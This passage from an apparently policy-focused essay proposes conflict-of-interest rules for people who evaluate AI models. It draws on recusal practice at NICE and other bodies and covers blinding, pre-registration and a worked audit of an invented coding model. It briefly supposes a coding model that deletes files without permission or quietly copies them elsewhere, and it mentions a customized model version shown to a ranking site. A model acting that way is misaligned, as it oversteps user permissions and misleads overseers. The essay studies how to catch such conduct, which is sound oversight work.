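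Using a rival's model can be difficult inside a company. Anthropic would probably not let an evaluator send confidential training data to a model on OpenAI's servers. She could instead run an open-weight model on Anthropic's own computers. It might be less capable than Claude, but she could use it to repeat the most important parts of the analysis and look into any differences in the results herself.

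## Rules an AI oversight body could adopt

Health agencies, research funders and universities handle conflicts of interest with a range of measures, from noting the conflict on the record to having the person leave the room. An AI oversight body could adopt these measures almost unchanged. Deciding which measure fits which kind of AI use would be harder, because the existing rules mostly concern money, jobs and reputations.

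### A graded scale

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses expert committees to advise England's health service on treatments. In a policy it reissued in November 2025, NICE (2018) provides for three responses when a committee member declares an interest:

- **Open declaration.** The member takes part in everything.
- **Partial exclusion.** She can join the discussion or answer questions, but can't help write the recommendation or make the decision.
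- **Complete exclusion.** She has no input on the topic and may not see the confidential papers.

The UK National Screening Committee's *Mitigating conflicts of interests in UK NSC work* gives examples for the same scale. A researcher who takes part in a study of a treatment but receives nothing for it can discuss the treatment but not vote on it. A doctor who receives money from the manufacturer takes no part in the discussion or the vote.

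Other institutions differ in how much recusal they require. UKRI's *Conflicts of interest*, which covers Britain's medical research grants, says panel members may have to leave the room, take no part in scoring and lose access to reviewers' comments. UC Merced's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2018), for a university research committee, favors the least recusal that avoids the conflict. It lets even a member with a severe conflict tell the committee what she knows before withdrawing.

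All these rules are in force, but none mentions AI use. The scale below adapts them by inference.

| Step | Which evaluators it would cover | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Light users who pay the public price and could easily switch | Everything |
| Declaration | Heavy users with a good alternative, and people with privileged access that they use only for testing or agree to give up | Everything, with their use on record |
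| Partial recusal | Heavy users who would lose more than a working day a month without the model, and people who keep privileged access for their own work | Help design tests, demonstrate the model and answer questions, but not lead, grade or vote |
| Full recusal | People who own shares in the developer, are discussing a job there, or have a partner who stands to gain | Nothing on that model |

The cutoff of one working day a month is arbitrary, and an oversight body might reasonably choose half a day or two days.

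NICE counts avoiding a loss as a benefit, so its definition of an interest could cover someone who wants to keep using an AI tool. But it doesn't treat having the disease under discussion as an interest, even though a patient may badly want a new drug. Defenders of heavy users could fairly cite this exception, but a patient also bears the risk that the drug is harmful, whereas much of the harm from an AI model may fall on people who never use it. Patients who appear as experts before NICE's drug appraisal committees also give evidence without taking part in the decision, which is close to what partial recusal would require of heavy users.

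The chair of an oversight body needs a stricter standard than its other members. NICE bars anyone with a direct interest in a guideline's subject from chairing the committee that writes it, because a chair has more influence over the outcome. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which assesses whether substances cause cancer, lets some experts attend its meetings as "Invited Specialists". According to IARC's *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018), they may not chair a meeting or draft text that interprets the cancer data.

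A heavy user of an AI model might have to recuse herself from most of her job. NICE also has a rule that would prevent this. It does not appoint members whom it would probably have to exclude from more than half of a committee's discussions. Under that rule, an evaluator who depends on Claude could join a body that spends 30% of its time on Anthropic's models, but not one that spends 60%.

### What a declaration of use should record

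A form for AI evaluators should record how large a stake is, as well as whether one exists. The questions below are inferred from the evidence on bias and dependence. Both the evaluator who answers them and Larkspur, the company that makes the evaluator's coding model, are invented.

| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Which product do you use, and what for? | Larkspur's coding model, to write and check software |
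| How many hours did you use it last month? | 105, according to the account records |
| Who pays for it? | My employer, at the public price |
| Do you get any special terms, such as free credits or early access? | No |
| How much longer would your work take with the next best tool? | About 10%, based on a two-week trial |
| What finished work of yours relies on it? | About half of our testing software |
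| Have you recommended or criticized it in public? | I wrote one enthusiastic blog post |

This evaluator would need about 10.5 extra hours a month without the model, which puts her above the cutoff for partial recusal. The trial matters because people's guesses about such figures are unreliable. But two weeks with another tool is a rough test, since she would probably get better at using it.

NICE's declarations of interest cover the previous 12 months. NICE asks members to update them before each meeting and again when the meeting starts. AI evaluators would need similar reminders, because they can become dependent on a new model within weeks.

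NICE staff also check applicants' declarations against a public register of drug company payments. AI companies could publish a similar register of evaluators who receive free credits or early access from them. Private subscriptions would still be hard to verify, and an evaluator might reasonably object to publishing how many hours she spends talking to a chatbot. The body could keep the exact figure on file and publish only a range.

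The closest existing rule for AI experts is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the EU's scientific panel on AI. It bars members from being employed by an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. A paid subscription is a contract, so an expert who pays for a chatbot she depends on could ask whether the rule covers her.

### Who decides

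People are poor judges of their own bias, so evaluators should disclose the facts and someone else should decide how to handle the conflict. At NICE, staff review members' interests before each meeting and agree on a response with the chair. If the staff and chair disagree with the member, the question can go to a director, and then to a panel of two non-executive directors and one person from outside the team involved. NICE records the panel's advice for use in later cases.

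The EU's scientific panel has a secretariat that identifies and manages conflicts. The Commission assigns tasks after consulting the panel's chair, and can take conflicts into account. The Commission also keeps a reserve list of qualified experts to replace members who leave. Everyone at a small evaluation organization might use the model under review, but the organization could ask another organization's conflict officer to decide how to handle the conflicts.

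UC Merced lets members step aside without explaining why. This makes recusal easier for someone whose reason is private, such as a relationship. But an oversight body that lets a conflicted person stay should have to explain its decision. NICE records interests and the action it took in its minutes, and the UK National Screening Committee includes them in its published reports. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues propose requiring a prominent public justification for any departure from the usual safeguards.

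A published waiver should state what the person stands to lose, how the body tried to find someone else, and what it did to limit the risk. The waiver should also expire at the end of the review, so that a temporary shortage of evaluators isn't used to justify extending it indefinitely.

Someone has to enforce these rules. NICE investigates reported breaches and publishes anonymized information about them each year. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* proposes that the bodies overseeing AI auditors accept complaints, protect whistleblowers and publish the results of disciplinary cases.

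### Hiding which model it is

An evaluator can't favor a model if she doesn't know which one she is grading. Hiding the model's identity is called blinding, and researchers already do it when they compare models. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The researchers removed identifying details from the answers and, where they could, distinctive formatting. They gave each answer a neutral label, shuffled the order separately for each grader, and stored the key to the labels where graders couldn't see it.

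A team that reviews a single model needs an extra step to hide which model wrote each transcript, since everyone knows whose model is under review. It can give the same tasks to two rival models and mix the transcripts together.

There is good evidence that labels affect judgment. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people compared literary passages written by humans and by AI. They chose the AI's passage 13.7 percentage points more often when it was falsely labeled as human than when it was labeled correctly. For AI graders, the difference was 34.3 points. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that company names also affect AI graders' choices. With false labels, Gemini's preference for text labeled as Claude's rose from about 11% to 51%.

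Blinding fails when a grader recognizes the model's style. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a program to tell which of five models had written a piece of text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a similar test with four smaller models, accuracy was still 91.4% when the models were told to write in plain text without lists or bold type. Accuracy also stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the answers. In safety testing, rewriting could also remove odd wording that a grader needs to see.

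Sun and colleagues tested a program, and people may be much worse at identifying a transcript's source. Heavy users are probably the hardest graders to blind because they know the model's habits, and blinding also matters most for them. The team can check whether the blinding worked by asking graders to guess the source of each transcript. If they do much better than chance, the report should mention it.

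### Fixing the criteria before testing

An evaluator who hopes a model will pass can loosen the passing standard after she sees the results. Suppose a coding model deletes files without permission in four of 150 tasks. If nobody set a limit beforehand, she may decide that four is acceptable or that one of the four was the user's fault.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measurements and criteria for success before they know any results. This practice, called pre-registration, is accepted in scientific research but is still a proposal for AI audits.

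Fixed criteria can themselves be biased, so someone without a stake should set the pass mark. Fixed criteria can also miss problems that nobody anticipated. For example, a model might delete no files but quietly copy them to another computer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to stay free to widen an inquiry as problems emerge, and they consider loosely structured red-teaming essential for finding new problems. A report can give the results of the planned tests and then separately describe anything unexpected.

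### Buying access like any other customer

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that rates products, buys what it tests from ordinary shops. According to its *Research & Testing*, staff or anonymous shoppers pay full retail price, and it accepts no free samples. It also buys its test cars from dealers, partly to avoid the special versions that manufacturers want to showcase. Quality Assurance Magazine's *Is Consumer Reports Testing Your Food's Safety?* explains that it buys food from at least three production lots and then blinds the samples.

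An AI evaluator who bought access as an ordinary customer would owe the company nothing and would test what the public gets. If the company didn't know who she was, it would also find it harder to give her special treatment.

A case from April 2025 shows why this matters. LMArena, a website that ranks models by asking people to choose between two answers, had tested a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized to appeal to people. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

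An evaluator who buys her own access gets the public version, so she doesn't have to work out why a test version might differ from it. The reason can be innocent. Consumer Reports once noticed that Volkswagen's press cars had plastic covers on the trunk hinges that customers' cars apparently lacked. Ernst, in *Consumer Reports Asks Is VW Building Better Cars for Journalist*, thought the company had probably just cut a small cost before full production.

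The main limit is that nobody can buy an unreleased model. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, examines versions as close as possible to the one the company plans to release and discloses which settings it had. It also asks for versions without safety filters, which the public can't buy either. An evaluator could do the same before release and then repeat the most important tests through a retail account. Consumer Reports similarly rents some new cars from manufacturers but buys the ones it rates.

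Anonymity may also fail. A company might recognize a tester from hundreds of questions about dangerous viruses and could close her account for asking them. Retail testing is expensive as well. Consumer Reports expects to spend more than $30 million a year on testing and reviewing products, an amount few AI evaluators could afford.

### Separate accounts, second suppliers and mixed panels

No AI evaluator is known to have tried the measures in this section to address conflicts of interest from personal use, so the case for them is mostly inference.

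**Separate accounts** keep an evaluator's testing apart from her everyday work. Her organization can make sure she doesn't use free test tokens for other projects. A new account also has no stored memories of her that could change the model's answers. But the company may be able to link the two accounts, and separating them doesn't make her any less attached to the product.

**Using a second supplier** reduces what an overseer would lose if she had to give up her main one. Suppose switching to a rival's coding agent would take her 40 hours of relearning and then leave her 5% slower. If she already uses the rival one week in four, she has done most of the relearning, and the main remaining loss is the 5%. The best indirect evidence is Pham-Kanter's result for FDA advisers with ties to competing companies. The second subscription costs money, and it won't help if both products run on the same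 underlying model. She would also still have a stake in any rule that would restrict every company.

**A mixed panel** includes light users and non-users, who can question things that heavy users take for granted. Similarly, when NICE needs people with strong views on a contentious subject, it tries to balance them. A panel of three enthusiasts and one non-user isn't balanced, however, and the non-user may defer to colleagues who know more. She should read a random sample of transcripts and write down her view before she hears theirs. Non-users can be biased too, since some avoid AI because they dislike it.

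### A worked example

In this invented example, an oversight body has to decide whether Larkspur's new coding model stays within the permissions its users give it. The body has a team of five, and a conflict officer from another organization assigns their roles.

| Member | Interest | Step | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Uses Larkspur's current model 105 hours a month, and her employer pays | Partial recusal | Helps design the tests and answers questions |
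| Tom | Has free premium access, which he uses two hours a week | Declaration, once he gives it up | Grades and votes |
| Lena | Used to work at Larkspur and has shares she can't sell | Full recusal | None |
| Marcus | His partner is an engineer at Larkspur and owns shares | Full recusal | None |
| Ruth | Doesn't use AI, but has years of experience in software security | No action | Leads, grades and votes |

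Brundage and colleagues would let Lena work on the audit in a junior role if she disclosed her shares, but NICE would normally send her out of the room. The officer follows NICE because two other people can do the grading. Marcus's case depends on what his partner could gain. NICE usually lets a member stay if their spouse only does research in the area, but may exclude the member if a close relative could profit.

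Ruth can recognize a security failure but does not know how to get the best results from a coding model. Priya therefore tunes the setup on practice tasks, and Ruth sets the pass mark and chooses the final tasks. If Priya also ran the final tests, she could make the model look more careful by giving it unusually clear instructions.

The team gives 150 tasks to Larkspur's model and to two rivals, which produces 450 transcripts. An administrator hides which model produced each transcript and keeps the key. At five minutes per transcript, Ruth and Tom each need 37.5 hours to read them all, compared with 12.5 hours for Larkspur's alone. They have agreed that the model fails if it exceeds its permissions in more than three tasks.

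Ruth finds five violations by Larkspur's model, and Tom finds three of the same five. Both also guess which company's model produced each transcript. Ruth is right 160 times out of 450, about what she would get by chance. Tom is right 270 times, so blinding has largely failed for him, and he recognized Larkspur's model in both of the transcripts they disagree on. An evaluator from another organization, who relies on a rival's product, reads those two without knowing how Ruth and Tom graded them. If she finds a violation in either, the model fails.

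The published report would disclose that:

- an adviser who used Larkspur's current model for about 105 hours a month helped to design the tests but did not grade or vote
- one of the two voting members had free premium access until the review began and has agreed not to accept it again for a year
- two members withdrew, one because of shares and one because of a partner's job
- the graders disagreed about two transcripts, and one of them could often recognize the model
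- an officer from another organization assigned the roles, for reasons given in an appendix.

Readers don't need to know who Marcus's partner is, or exactly how much Lena's shares are worth.

### If every candidate is a heavy user

Suppose Ruth, Tom and every possible replacement also use Larkspur's model all day, and each would lose more than a working day a month without it. If they all partially recused themselves, nobody would be left to lead or vote.

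The rule of necessity would let some members go ahead, but only if their sole conflict is one that nobody can avoid. Lena and Marcus would still have to withdraw, because not everyone shares their financial ties. The officer would publish a waiver for Priya, Tom and Ruth and appoint the one with the least to lose as leader. If the review could wait a month, the leader could use a second supplier's product during that time.

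The team could also rely less on judgment. A program can count how often the model changed files outside the folder it had permission to use, and the graders' preference for a coding agent wouldn't affect the count. For the transcripts that need a human reader, each grader could write down the best case against the model before voting. Listing the weaknesses in their own case helped the students in the motorcycle experiment, though they weren't judging a product they relied on. Blinding the graders would be less dependable because all three would know the model's style.

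Someone who can't test a model may still be able to check part of the work. For example, a security specialist who has never used AI could read the file records for a random sample of tasks. She could tell whether the model had opened a folder it was supposed to leave alone, though not whether the team had drawn out everything the model could do.

If this team gave the model a failing result, its dependence on the model would make the finding more believable, since all three members would be voting against their own convenience. A pass would deserve more caution, so the body could make it provisional, publish as many of the transcripts as it safely could, and pay a second team to repeat the tests through ordinary customer accounts after release. The second team might also be heavy users, but it would have no earlier verdict of its own to defend.
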